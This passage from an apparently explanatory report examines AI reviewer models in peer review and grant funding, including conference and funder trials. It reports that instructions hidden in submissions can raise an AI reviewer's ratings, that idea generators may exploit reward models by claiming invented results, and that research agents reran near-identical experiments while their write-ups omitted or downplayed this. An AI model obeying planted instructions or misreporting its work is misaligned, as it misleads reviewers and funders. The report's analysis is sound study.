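These results cover small changes and two predictors built on the same language model. The rewrites in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* were broader and raised scores with several models. Yang and Wang also cite a study of whole-paper revisions, in which the correlation between AI reviewers' scores was 0.80 for the original papers but only 0.09 to 0.42 for the gains from revision. Larger changes may therefore raise scores across models more often than single-paragraph edits do, though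 still unreliably.

### Inflated ratings and embedded instructions

Some prompted models rate weak papers so generously that those papers need little help to pass. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its average rating was 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. For ICLR papers with an average human rating of 3.5, the model's ratings were 2.48 points higher, but for those with an average of 7.5, they were slightly lower. Under the model's ratings, 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers would have passed a cutoff of 5.

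With scores this close together, a small artificial increase would move a paper past many others even if a funder raised its cutoff. The ratings also depended on the requester's instructions. The model gave an 8 to 7 percent of papers when told to be a tough evaluator, compared with 66 percent when it had neither that instruction nor reference papers for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues found that instructions embedded in a submission could also change the model's rating and the weaknesses it reported. Unlike confident writing, such instructions have no legitimate use in a research paper. Zhu and colleagues noted in September 2025 that many conferences and publishers did not explicitly treat the practice as misconduct.

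### How a reviewer model becomes a reward

An author may try dozens of versions of a paper, but training an AI idea generator can involve many thousands of attempts. Tong and colleagues trained their idea generator, Scientific Thinker, using the judgments of Scientific Judge, a model they had trained on citations.

Training starts from a published paper. Scientific Thinker reads its title and abstract and writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract of its own. Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other one, and an idea's reward is the share of these comparisons that it wins:

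reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

If four ideas win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The training method subtracts the average reward, 0.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.37, to get 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. It then makes the generator more likely to write ideas like those with positive values and less likely to write ideas like the rest. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from its original behaviour. The training set contains 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025.

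This reward only compares ideas with each other. Even if all four are worthless, the one that wins every comparison still gets a reward of 1. The average reward in each group is always 0.5, so it can't show whether the ideas are improving.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) scored each idea separately in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, a paper listed at ICML 2026. They used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers, and sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year. They then trained a reward model on half of the papers to predict an idea's level from the goal and the idea. It predicted the exact level 48 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.

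The generator was trained on the other half of the papers, first learning to reproduce the real idea when given the goal. It then wrote four ideas for each goal, and each idea received a reward from 0 for the lowest predicted level to 5 for the highest. As with Scientific Thinker, training made the ideas with above-average rewards more likely. Using different papers for the two models reduces the risk that the generator earns rewards for ideas the reward model has memorized, but the reward model can still make errors on new ideas.

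Both systems learn from citations, but developers could use a model of reviewers' scores in the same way, as CycleResearcher does.

### Who judged the gains

Tong and colleagues compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training. The larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5 percent of the comparisons, and 83.0 percent when the starting papers came from after the training period. Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided each winner by majority vote, with no human judges. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas in experiments.

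Citations seem to explain only part of the improvement. The researchers trained another generator with a reward model that had never learned from citations, and it still won 73.0 percent of comparisons with the original model, and 70.5 percent on the later papers. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement over an even split came without any citation training. An ordinary language model may already be able to recognize promising ideas to some degree. But the generator may also have learned to write in a way that language models in general rate highly, and judgments from a panel of language models can't distinguish between these explanations.

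Kale and colleagues used GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to judge whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the real idea for the same goal. By majority vote, the share of ideas judged impactful rose from 30.7 percent before the generator was trained to 51.7 percent after. The share rose with all three judges, but after training it was 81.8 percent with GPT-4.1 and only 19.9 percent with GPT-5.1.

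Kale and colleagues observe that training made the ideas more concrete and closer to something an engineer could build, which could be an improvement. However, one of their examples, an idea for detecting faked faces, includes the claim that the method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although it was only a proposal. A single example doesn't show that the reward encouraged such claims. But a reward model that gives them higher scores would encourage them, because the generator can invent a result without running an experiment.

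*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises whole papers in response to its own AI reviewer. The average score of 30 papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53 at their best revision. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which *AppliedScientist* takes as evidence of real improvement. The second reviewer's scores rule out some quirks of the first reviewer as the cause, but not biases that the two models share.

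Taking the highest of several noisy scores also makes a paper appear to improve. Suppose a model's scores for an unchanged paper have a standard deviation of 0.5, about what *Style over Substance?* measured for four of its six models. The highest of five new scores would then be about 0.6 points above the first score on average.

The evidence would be stronger if people judged the ideas without knowing which came from the trained generator, and stronger still if researchers carried the ideas out. Yang and Wang cite research showing that when developers optimize against a learned score, the score can keep rising while performance on the goal it represents stalls or declines. A test that measures only a similar score could miss that stall or decline.

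### Do high-scoring ideas work?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas that impress reviewers lead to good research. It used 43 ideas for language-model research that experts had scored out of 10 in an earlier study. Human researchers had written 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned an idea within a preferred topic, spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then scored the results, also out of 10, without knowing where the ideas had come from.

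| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every quality before anyone tried them, but their scores then fell significantly more and ended up lower on every quality. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but it does not show that they were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant when the analysis counted each idea once.

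Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers also had to simplify some plans. In six AI ideas, they replaced the proposed human evaluations with automatic ones. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

A model that perfectly predicted the initial scores would have favoured the AI ideas because of an advantage that did not last. For most qualities, an idea's score before it was carried out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. This is a problem for any reward based on reviewers' ratings of untested ideas, even if the reward model reproduces those ratings perfectly. Training a generator on such a reward could widen the gap between the two scores, but Si and colleagues did not test this because their system was not trained that way.

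The study covers only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and its idea generator is far behind the best systems of late 2026. The final outcome was still reviewers' opinion, although the reviewers could now see results. Stronger models may propose ideas that hold up better when tested, and developers can train models on experimental results instead of opinions about ideas.

### Is this worse than writing for human reviewers?

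Applicants already write for reviewers by copying the structure of successful proposals, emphasizing the funder's priorities and asking colleagues how a panel will react. Human reviewers respond to style. *Style over Substance?* cites preliminary evidence from a controlled experiment that reviewers rated abstracts lower when the same content was written in English that seemed non-native. It also cites a simulated review experiment that found a modest link between writing style and recommendations to publish.

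Models may even be fairer than human reviewers to papers written in a non-native style of English. The October 2026 experiment also compared native and non-native styles, and none of the six models showed a significant preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored the native version higher for 19 percent of papers and the non-native version higher for 21 percent. The results show that the models don't reward every kind of polish, but they can't show that the models were less biased than people, because the experiment included no human reviewers.

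A human panel usually gives an applicant one decision per round, which may take months. An applicant with a copy of the model, or a good substitute, can test many versions of a proposal without the funder seeing them. Yang and Wang's larger predictors took about 1.4 seconds to score a paper on a single graphics card, or more than 60,000 versions a day. This testing helps only if the changes affect the score.

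If the same model scores every application, a trick that raises its scores can work repeatedly, including at other funders that use the model. With a human panel, the trick may fail the next time, because the members change between rounds and a sentence that impresses one reviewer may irritate another. Keeping the model secret would make such tricks harder to find, but applicants could still learn from past decisions or from a similar public model.

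If half of this year's applications make the same exaggerated claim, panel members may become suspicious and discount it, but a fixed model will keep giving it high scores until someone discovers the problem and changes the model. In an AI research system, the generator can adapt to the reviewer model's mistakes within a single training run, before anyone has read or tested any of the ideas.

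## Trials of AI review at conferences and funding bodies

Most tests of reviewer models use past papers and proposals. Conferences and funders have also tried AI in live review, where people can ignore it, defer to it or break the rules on its use. These trials differ in how much authority they gave the AI and in what they measured. A trial can show that reviews improved, or that people liked them, without showing that the institution chose better work.

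### Private feedback on reviews

AI has the least authority when it only comments on reviews and people judge the papers. ICLR tested this in 2025 on about 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which looked for vague comments, apparent misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. It sent suggestions privately to reviewers, who could ignore them or revise their reviews.

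Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. Authors and reviewers had longer discussions when the reviewer had been selected for feedback. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

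The ICLR trial provides good evidence that the feedback improved some reviews, but little evidence about its effect on selection. Acceptance rates can stay the same while individual decisions get better or worse, and nearly three-quarters of the reviewers changed nothing, so any effect on decisions was bound to be small. To find out whether the feedback made decisions more consistent, ICLR would have needed a second committee to review some of the papers, as NeurIPS had in 2014 and 2021.

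### AI reviews beside human ones

AAAI, another large AI conference, showed AI reviews to authors and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that every main-track paper in full review at the 2026 meeting received one clearly labelled AI review. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. Its reviews contained no score or recommendation.

In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on some qualities, including technical accuracy and suggestions for the research. The system also found more weaknesses in test papers than a simple prompted model did. The survey measured satisfaction and the test measured one part of review quality, but neither measured the selection of papers. Because every paper got an AI review, there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews changed any decisions.

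A review without a vote can still affect scores if reviewers read it before settling on their own. Suppose three reviewers have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as in the earlier examples, and the AI's opinion is equally noisy. Without the AI, the noise variance of the reviewers' average score is 1.44 / 3, or 0.48. If each reviewer instead gives a score halfway between their own opinion and the AI's, their own noise contributes 0.36 / 3, or 0.12, and the AI's contributes 0.36, because all three share it. The total is still 0.48, so the average is no more accurate. But the reviewers now differ from each other half as much, and a chair would conclude that the score had become much more reliable.

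### Rules and actual use at ICLR and ICML

Reviewers also use AI on their own initiative. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for what they submitted. If Pangram Labs' estimate of 21 percent is right, AI wrote about 16,000 of the reviews in full. Unlike AAAI's labelled AI reviews, these included scores and counted as the opinions of human experts. AI therefore probably influenced decisions more at ICLR, where nobody had planned a trial, than at AAAI.

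ICML, a machine-learning conference of similar size, had two policies on reviewers' use of language models for 2026. One banned it, and the other let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. The organizers then hid instructions in the submitted papers for language models to include particular phrases in their reviews. In March 2026 they reported that 506 reviewers under the stricter policy had broken it, and they rejected 497 submissions by these reviewers.

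Authors can use the same technique to get a better rating from a model. ICML's check caught only reviewers who gave the file to a model and left the phrases in, so the real number was probably higher. It measured whether reviewers followed a rule, not whether the reviews they wrote with AI were worse than others.

James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, predicts in the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that reviewers will assess grant proposals with the same AI agents that applicants use to write them. A funder that bans AI review may therefore still get a good deal of AI review, from tools it did not choose and cannot examine.

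### Screening at "la Caixa"

Most funders that use AI in the selection process use it to choose reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list the national science funders of China and Russia, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research and the Research Council of Norway. One of the Russian funder's main aims is to reduce the influence of panel chairs, who might otherwise pick reviewers to suit their own views. These systems don't evaluate proposals, but the choice of reviewers can easily determine whether a proposal is funded.

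The "la Caixa" Foundation gives its models a more direct role. Before the first trial, the foundation checked whether its reviewers had favoured applicants by characteristics such as gender or geography, and found no evidence of systematic bias. It trained the models only on the scientific text, without information about applicants or their institutions. These precautions were reasonable, but text can still give clues about an applicant, and the check could not detect a bias against unusual ideas.

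In 2023 the models' bottom class covered scores below 5.54 on the scale from 1 to 8, and the top class began at 6.19, so the middle class was only 0.65 points wide. At the Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, a typical reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the application's average, on a slightly shorter scale. If reviewers at "la Caixa" vary as much, many proposals in the training data would have landed in a different class with different reviewers. Requiring all three models to agree protects against some of the resulting errors, but all three learned from the same scores.

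Human checkers are the second safeguard. In the 2022 trial they reviewed 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged by placing them in the bottom class, and 13 that no model had flagged. The checkers agreed to discard two proposals that went on to win grants. All three models had flagged one of these, but the other was among the 13 unflagged proposals, so the checkers made a mistake there that the models had avoided. None of the 30 proposals that the checkers returned to the pool reached the interviews.

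In 2023 the checkers returned 35 proposals to the selection process, and one reached the interviews. None of the 65 proposals returned across both years won a grant. If they had been typical, about ten would have reached the interviews and three or four would have won grants. The models were therefore good at finding proposals that the foundation's own process would reject.

The checks still had some value. The checkers returned 26 percent of flagged proposals in the 2022 trial and 36 percent in 2023, so they were not simply approving whatever the models flagged. Figures in Nature for a later round work out to 38 percent. Two years are too few to judge a safeguard against rare mistakes. But the results suggest that a quick look by an experienced reviewer is weak protection for an unusual proposal, since the reviewer may expect a winner to look like the proposals the models score highly.

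Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told the checkers that the models have no criteria of their own and only compare a proposal with earlier ones. They warned that the models might therefore flag a very innovative proposal, and said it was the checkers' job to recognize its value. The checkers replied that the foundation's written guidelines should emphasize this more.

To help explain a decision, the system also scores each section of a proposal separately, then scores the proposal with one section left out. For one proposal, the predicted quality rose when the system left out the section on ethical and social issues. This result could help a checker see what drives a score, but an applicant who took it as advice would delete the ethics section. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider explainability the system's main limitation.

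Applicants also cannot appeal a removal. The foundation has never offered appeals against ordinary rejections either, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, several of whom work for the foundation or its contractors, call for a way to contest removals. They argue that removals are different because the checkers look only briefly and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm.

The retraining plan is a bigger concern because it would preserve the screen's mistakes. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues want to label discarded proposals as bottom-class in the new training data, even though reviewers never scored them. They rely on the checkers to keep these data accurate, but the checkers can miss the same mistakes.

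The whole selection process costs about 3 percent of the programme's funding, or roughly €750,000 on a budget of €25 million. Even if removing 13 percent of the proposals cut that cost by 13 percent, it would save less than €100,000 a year, before paying for the models and the checkers. The foundation's stronger argument is that experts should spend less time on immature proposals, which still make up about 30 percent of the proposals they receive.

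The 2022 trial came closest of these to measuring the quality of selection, because it compared the models' choices with the results of a full process that did not use them. But the standard was the foundation's own decisions, which are also uncertain. In 2020, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places in rankings of about 12 between the reviewers' scores and the interviews.

### CRANE's rejection of half its applications

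CRANE gave its AI tool more authority than "la Caixa" did. CRANE is a network of UK cybersecurity researchers funded by EPSRC, one of UKRI's research councils. In June 2026 it announced a competition for about £580,000 in grants of up to £50,000 each, for projects of up to nine months.

The call document from CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The panel's job included identifying applications that were not fundable. Reviewers and panel members were to judge seven things:

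- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the threat
- deliverability
- outputs and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

At a webinar that month, CRANE added that its use of AI would be "subject to institutional limitations".

Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to announce results by 11 September. On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any human saw them, and that academics were dismayed. On 5 October, it reported that CRANE had agreed to review all the applications again, including those that had passed the triage. UKRI had also faced criticism because it supports the network. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the competition as closed and did not mention the triage, the new review or any awards.

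CRANE had warned applicants about AI, but an applicant who read the whole call could fairly expect a person to assess every proposal. A panel cannot rank proposals or decide that they are unfundable if it never receives them. The call had also invited "speculative and adventurous proposals", which an automated screen is most likely to misjudge. One of its suggested research topics was how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

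CRANE's documents for the call do not name the tool or describe how it would apply the seven criteria. The tool may have been a prompted reviewer, since this was the main call of the network's first phase and CRANE probably had too few past scores of its own to train a predictor. The case is therefore not evidence about models that imitate reviewers, but it does show how applicants react when software rejects them with no human check, and how little they can find out afterwards.

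CRANE had given itself six weeks over the summer to review every proposal and hold a panel meeting, for grants of at most £50,000, which may help explain its interest in AI review. It planned to recruit reviewers from its own members, who could apply for the same money, so a tool with no stake in the result had some appeal. Full expert review of every small proposal can also take more effort than it is worth.

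But how many good proposals a funder loses depends heavily on the share its screen removes. Suppose a funder wants the top 10 percent of proposals by consensus score, and its model's scores correlate with the consensus at 0.39, the estimate for Gemma on UKRI applications. If the model removes the lowest-scoring 13 percent, as at "la Caixa" in 2023, the funder loses about 3 percent of the proposals it wants. If the model removes half, the funder loses about 23 percent of them. Even with a correlation of 0.7, removing half would lose about 5 percent. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than the model in these examples.

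By redoing the review, CRANE could learn how often the AI had rejected proposals that human reviewers wanted to fund. This would require comparing the two sets of decisions, and the new reviewers would need to be unaware of which proposals the AI had rejected. If they knew, the comparison would be of limited use, because they might defer to the AI or, after the protests, favor the proposals it had rejected.

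### UKRI's reforms

Two weeks before the CRANE story appeared, UKRI announced eight measures to speed up decisions and reduce the work of applying and reviewing, to be introduced from October 2026. One is to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI's councils made. Another is to test an initial triage in which UKRI staff, not AI, can reject applications. CRANE had gone well beyond what UKRI, its parent funder, was ready to try.

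The other measures include:

- limits on the number of applications
- fewer and larger awards for strategic priorities
- interviews for higher-risk awards
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals

UKRI's main reason for trialing AI review is its promise to halve processing times. *Improving the funding service* adds that researchers should spend more effort on results and less on writing and assessing a growing number of applications. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, describes the political pressure behind the plan. The science minister has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity", and UKRI's chief executive told MPs that the organization had "gulped" when the minister set the target. Salmon adds that AI-written applications are only part of the problem, because tighter budgets have left more researchers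 competing for fewer opportunities.

Measures that avoid AI also have risks. When a funder limits how many applications each university can submit, universities have to choose among their researchers. The review of peer review that UKRI commissioned, which Salmon quotes, warned that universities may do this with less care and experience than a funder would. A model would at least leave a record of how it scored every application. AI triage should be compared with these alternatives as well as with full review.

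UKRI also has longer-term reasons for its interest. Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) summarizes an explainer by Ben Steyn, who co-leads the UK Metascience Unit, a team that studies how to fund and organize research. Steyn argues that peer review is subjective, slow and costly, and that citations are a poor substitute for quality. The unit wants to develop a "basket of indicators" that use AI to measure qualities such as novelty, rigour and impact. Each indicator would have to pass several stages of validation. If that works, a funder could check whether its reviewers penalize new ideas by comparing a proposal's novelty with its predicted score. A model trained only to predict reviewers' scores would copy their bias.

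The unit has already funded some of the preparatory research, including the study of UKRI applications by Thelwall and colleagues. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a second project, which simulates review panels using funded and unfunded UKRI applications. Besides the synthesizer and the third reviewer, the team is testing AI triage and a set of specialist agents that each score one criterion, such as originality. It plans to measure how AI affects the consistency of decisions, the time they take and reviewers' workload, but all three could improve even if the funder chose worse projects.

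A retrospective trial is a sensible start because no applicant can lose a grant through it, but it has three weaknesses as a guide to live use. It treats past decisions as the right answer, so a model that found good projects the panels had missed would look inaccurate. Future applicants would write for the model, whereas those in the trial wrote for human reviewers. And since UKRI publishes details of the projects it funds, a recent language model may recognize some of the winners. The first weakness is the hardest to fix, but UKRI could reduce it by asking experts who do not know the original outcome to reassess the applications on which the AI and the panel disagreed most.

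*Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), an Innovation Research Caucus review with advice for UKRI, concludes that AI can make the administrative stages of assessment, including pre-screening, more efficient, but that funders should not use it for peer review or final decisions. Pre-screening is separate from final decisions when it only checks eligibility or sorts applications by subject, but a screen that judges quality makes the final decision on every proposal it rejects. CRANE's triage took place at the initial stage and ended the assessment for half the applicants.

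### The European Research Council's rule

By contrast, the European Research Council (ERC), which awards the EU's main grants for investigator-led research, bars its reviewers on principle from delegating the evaluation to an AI system or disclosing a proposal to an outside one. These two rules are the basis of its reviewer guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), dated 23 March.

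A reviewer who uploads a proposal to a public chatbot gives an unpublished idea to a company, which breaks data protection rules and could expose the reviewer to commercial liability. A secure model on the reviewer's own computer would solve that problem, but the European Research Council (ERC) still forbids using one to summarize or assess a proposal, because reviewers are responsible for understanding the whole proposal and judging its merit themselves. A reviewer who reads a summary is no longer evaluating the work as the applicant described it.

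A model's summary tends to leave out whatever does not fit the usual pattern, so if several reviewers use the same model, they will all miss the same things.

The guidelines apply the first rule strictly. Reviewers may not have AI write a first draft, even if they revise it, or ask it whether their review has missed something important. They may use it to search for information on the topic or to correct their language, as long as they don't disclose the proposal. A secure tool may also expand a reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no judgments, though the ERC would prefer the bullet points.

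The ban on checking for missed points has a drawback, because reviewers overlook many serious flaws and ICLR's trial suggests that private AI feedback can improve reviews without changing who decides. A tool like ICLR's would probably break the ERC's rule, since it has to interpret the paper to tell whether the reviewer has misread it. The ERC could reply that reviewers who expect a machine to catch their mistakes will read less carefully. That is plausible, but ICLR's trial did not measure it. The ERC's position doesn't depend on how accurate AI is, so better models alone would not give it a reason to change the rule.

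Other funders adopted similar rules earlier. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council banned generative AI from peer review over worries about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. UKRI says its current policy builds on a joint statement it signed with other UK funders in September 2023. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* says that generative AI must not be "tasked with understanding, summarising or evaluating" an application's content. It treats putting confidential material into such tools as a breach of research integrity.

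UKRI and the ERC currently have almost the same rules for individual reviewers, but they differ in what they are prepared to investigate. UKRI is testing whether it could run a model itself, under its own security and with the same tool for every applicant. That would remove the confidentiality problem and the unfairness of some reviewers secretly using AI while others do not. It would also expose every decision to the same model's errors, whereas reviewers who break the rules use different tools.

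The ERC's guidelines for panel members and outside reviewers do not discuss whether the council could use a model of its own. But they define delegation as any case in which an AI system has the task of understanding or evaluating a proposal. By that definition, the screen at "la Caixa" would count as delegation even with two people checking every rejection.

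## Ways to reduce the risk

The ERC's approach avoids the faults of reviewer models but keeps the noise and bias of human review. A funder that wants to use a model can change what the model learns, what it outputs, or how much depends on its score. Each change corrects some faults but not others.

### Training models on experimental results

A predictor trained on reviewers' scores copies their shared bias because nothing in its training data contradicts them. Training on experimental results can reduce this risk, because results can contradict reviewers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Each pair was labeled with the idea that had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). The system could also search earlier papers. On 1,585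 later pairs, it picked the better idea 77 percent of the time, up from 52 percent before training.

The system's lead over human experts is less certain. On 45 pairs, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time and the majority view of five specialists was right 48.9 percent of the time, a difference of seven pairs. On 33 pairs that compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, the system was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. The training pairs also come from published papers, and researchers rarely publish ideas that failed completely, so the training data contains few of the failures a funder most wants to avoid.

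Much smaller models can learn the same task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained on results from public leaderboards. The model was right on 77.1 percent of test pairs, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. But the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, which makes the test easier than predicting later work.

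In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put past results into a model's prompt instead of training the model on them. They collected 2,653 records of changes to the way AI models are trained or run, each with the measured gain or loss. Adding records from the same kind of experiment raised the average rank correlation between Claude Opus 5's predictions for new changes and the measured results from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to choose 3 experiments out of 16, the records cut the loss from missing the best one by 58 percent. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them.

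The records took 171,862 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) to produce, or about 65 per record. At $2.50 an hour, that is about $430,000. An AI company can afford this, but a funder of clinical trials could not buy thousands of trial results to train a model.

### Trying ideas instead of predicting their success

When experiments need few resources, an AI system can test ideas and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well general models do this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

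Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. In such a system, an unusual idea that works raises the score regardless of what a reviewer would have thought of it.

The tasks suit AI, however, because they have a well-defined problem and a score that usually takes under ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. The drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified had a major component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

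The research group Epoch AI found weaker results on less structured work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments, which made a better score by chance more likely. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

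A predictor trained on experimental results will be less reliable if AI agents supply those results and repeat experiments until one looks good, because the training data will include lucky results recorded as successes. Whoever collects the data would need to fix the number of runs in advance or have someone else repeat the experiments.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The best two met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, and models generally did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither these two newer models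 nor four others met Epoch's standard. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the output. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These weaknesses may not last, since the efficiency of the best models on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. For now, the evidence supports letting models choose experiments when there is a quick and clear measure of success, but gives much less support to letting them choose the research questions.

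### Research without quick or clear results

Most funders would struggle to collect enough results to train a model. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) covers 227 biomedical grants awarded after reviews between 1999 and 2006. Grantees filed their final reports an average of five years after review, and a third of the grants had no citations by 2014. The "la Caixa" programme makes about 30 grants a year, so with the same delay it would have results from only about 150 projects after ten years, and its topics and methods would have changed by then.

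Some research has no measurable outcome, even after ten years. A project that clarifies a concept or develops a theory can succeed without improving any test score, so people have to judge whether it succeeded. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, for example, uses experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals as its standard. It concentrates on comparisons where researchers agree, so it is least informative about contested ideas. A model trained on such preferences would again learn reviewers' opinions.

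Training on measurable results can also introduce bias. The project on a small language in the earlier example has no dataset or agreed measure of success, so a model trained on benchmark results would learn little about such work. A funder that relied on the model could end up moving money towards fields that already have benchmarks.

### Predicting a range of scores

A funder can use a model that predicts the probability of each possible score, as described earlier, to find disputed proposals with little extra work. The funder could send a proposal to a panel when the predicted chance of a top score is at least, say, 20 percent, even if the predicted average is below the cutoff. To check these predictions, the funder could take past proposals with a predicted 20 percent chance of a top score and see whether about a fifth of their reviews gave one.

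The predictions will probably be rough, because much of the disagreement seems to depend on how particular reviewers react to particular applications, which a model cannot predict from the application alone.

Some researchers would go further and favour disputed proposals, on the theory that disagreement signals high risk and high potential return. Barnett and colleagues tested this on their 227 grants, which typically had ten reviewers each. Grants with better average scores received more citations relative to their field and year. Disagreement did not predict citations, whether measured by the standard deviation of the scores or the gap between the highest and lowest. Disputed grants did not have more extreme results either.

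This is evidence against a general bonus for disagreement, but the study could not test rules that let one person rescue a proposal, such as the wildcards some panels give their members. Only 11 percent of applications won funding, so a proposal that one reviewer loved and the rest disliked had almost no chance. Disagreement among the funded grants mostly meant that one reviewer disliked a proposal the others favoured.

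Another option is to ask reviewers for better information. FAS designed a pilot, based on a method by Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, in which reviewers separately estimate a project's chance of success and its value if it succeeds. Each extra point on the FAS scale doubles the value, so if a 5 counts as one unit, an 8 counts as eight. A project with a 20 percent chance of an 8 is then worth 1.6 units on average, while one with a 90 percent chance of a 5 is worth 0.9. A model trained on both estimates could show that a project is unlikely to work but very valuable if it does, whereas a single score might make it look mediocre. Reviewers would have to do more work, and a funder would have to collect new scores before training a model.

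### Human checks and lotteries

Having people read every proposal the model rejects can catch mistakes that are noticeable on reading. The evidence from "la Caixa" is discouraging, since its checkers rescued no proposals that eventually won grants and agreed to discard two that did. A funder could make the check more independent by mixing the rejected proposals with an equal number that had passed, without telling the checkers which were which. That would double the reading, and it would not correct a bias that the checkers share with the model.

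A partial lottery keeps a funder from treating tiny differences in score as differences in merit. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates each proposal's rank from the reviewers' scores, with a range of uncertainty. It funds proposals whose range lies entirely above the funding line, rejects those whose range lies entirely below it, and can draw lots among the rest.

Suppose 100 proposals compete for 10 grants under a similar rule based on scores. The average scores have a reliability of 0.5, as at two of the Norwegian funders, and each proposal's score range has a 50 percent chance of containing its consensus score. Two or three proposals win outright, and about 25 enter a draw for the remaining seven or eight grants. The winners' consensus scores average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, compared with 1.24 if the funder takes the top ten. The lottery therefore loses about a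 fifth of the benefit of ranking, as measured by the reviewers' consensus scores.

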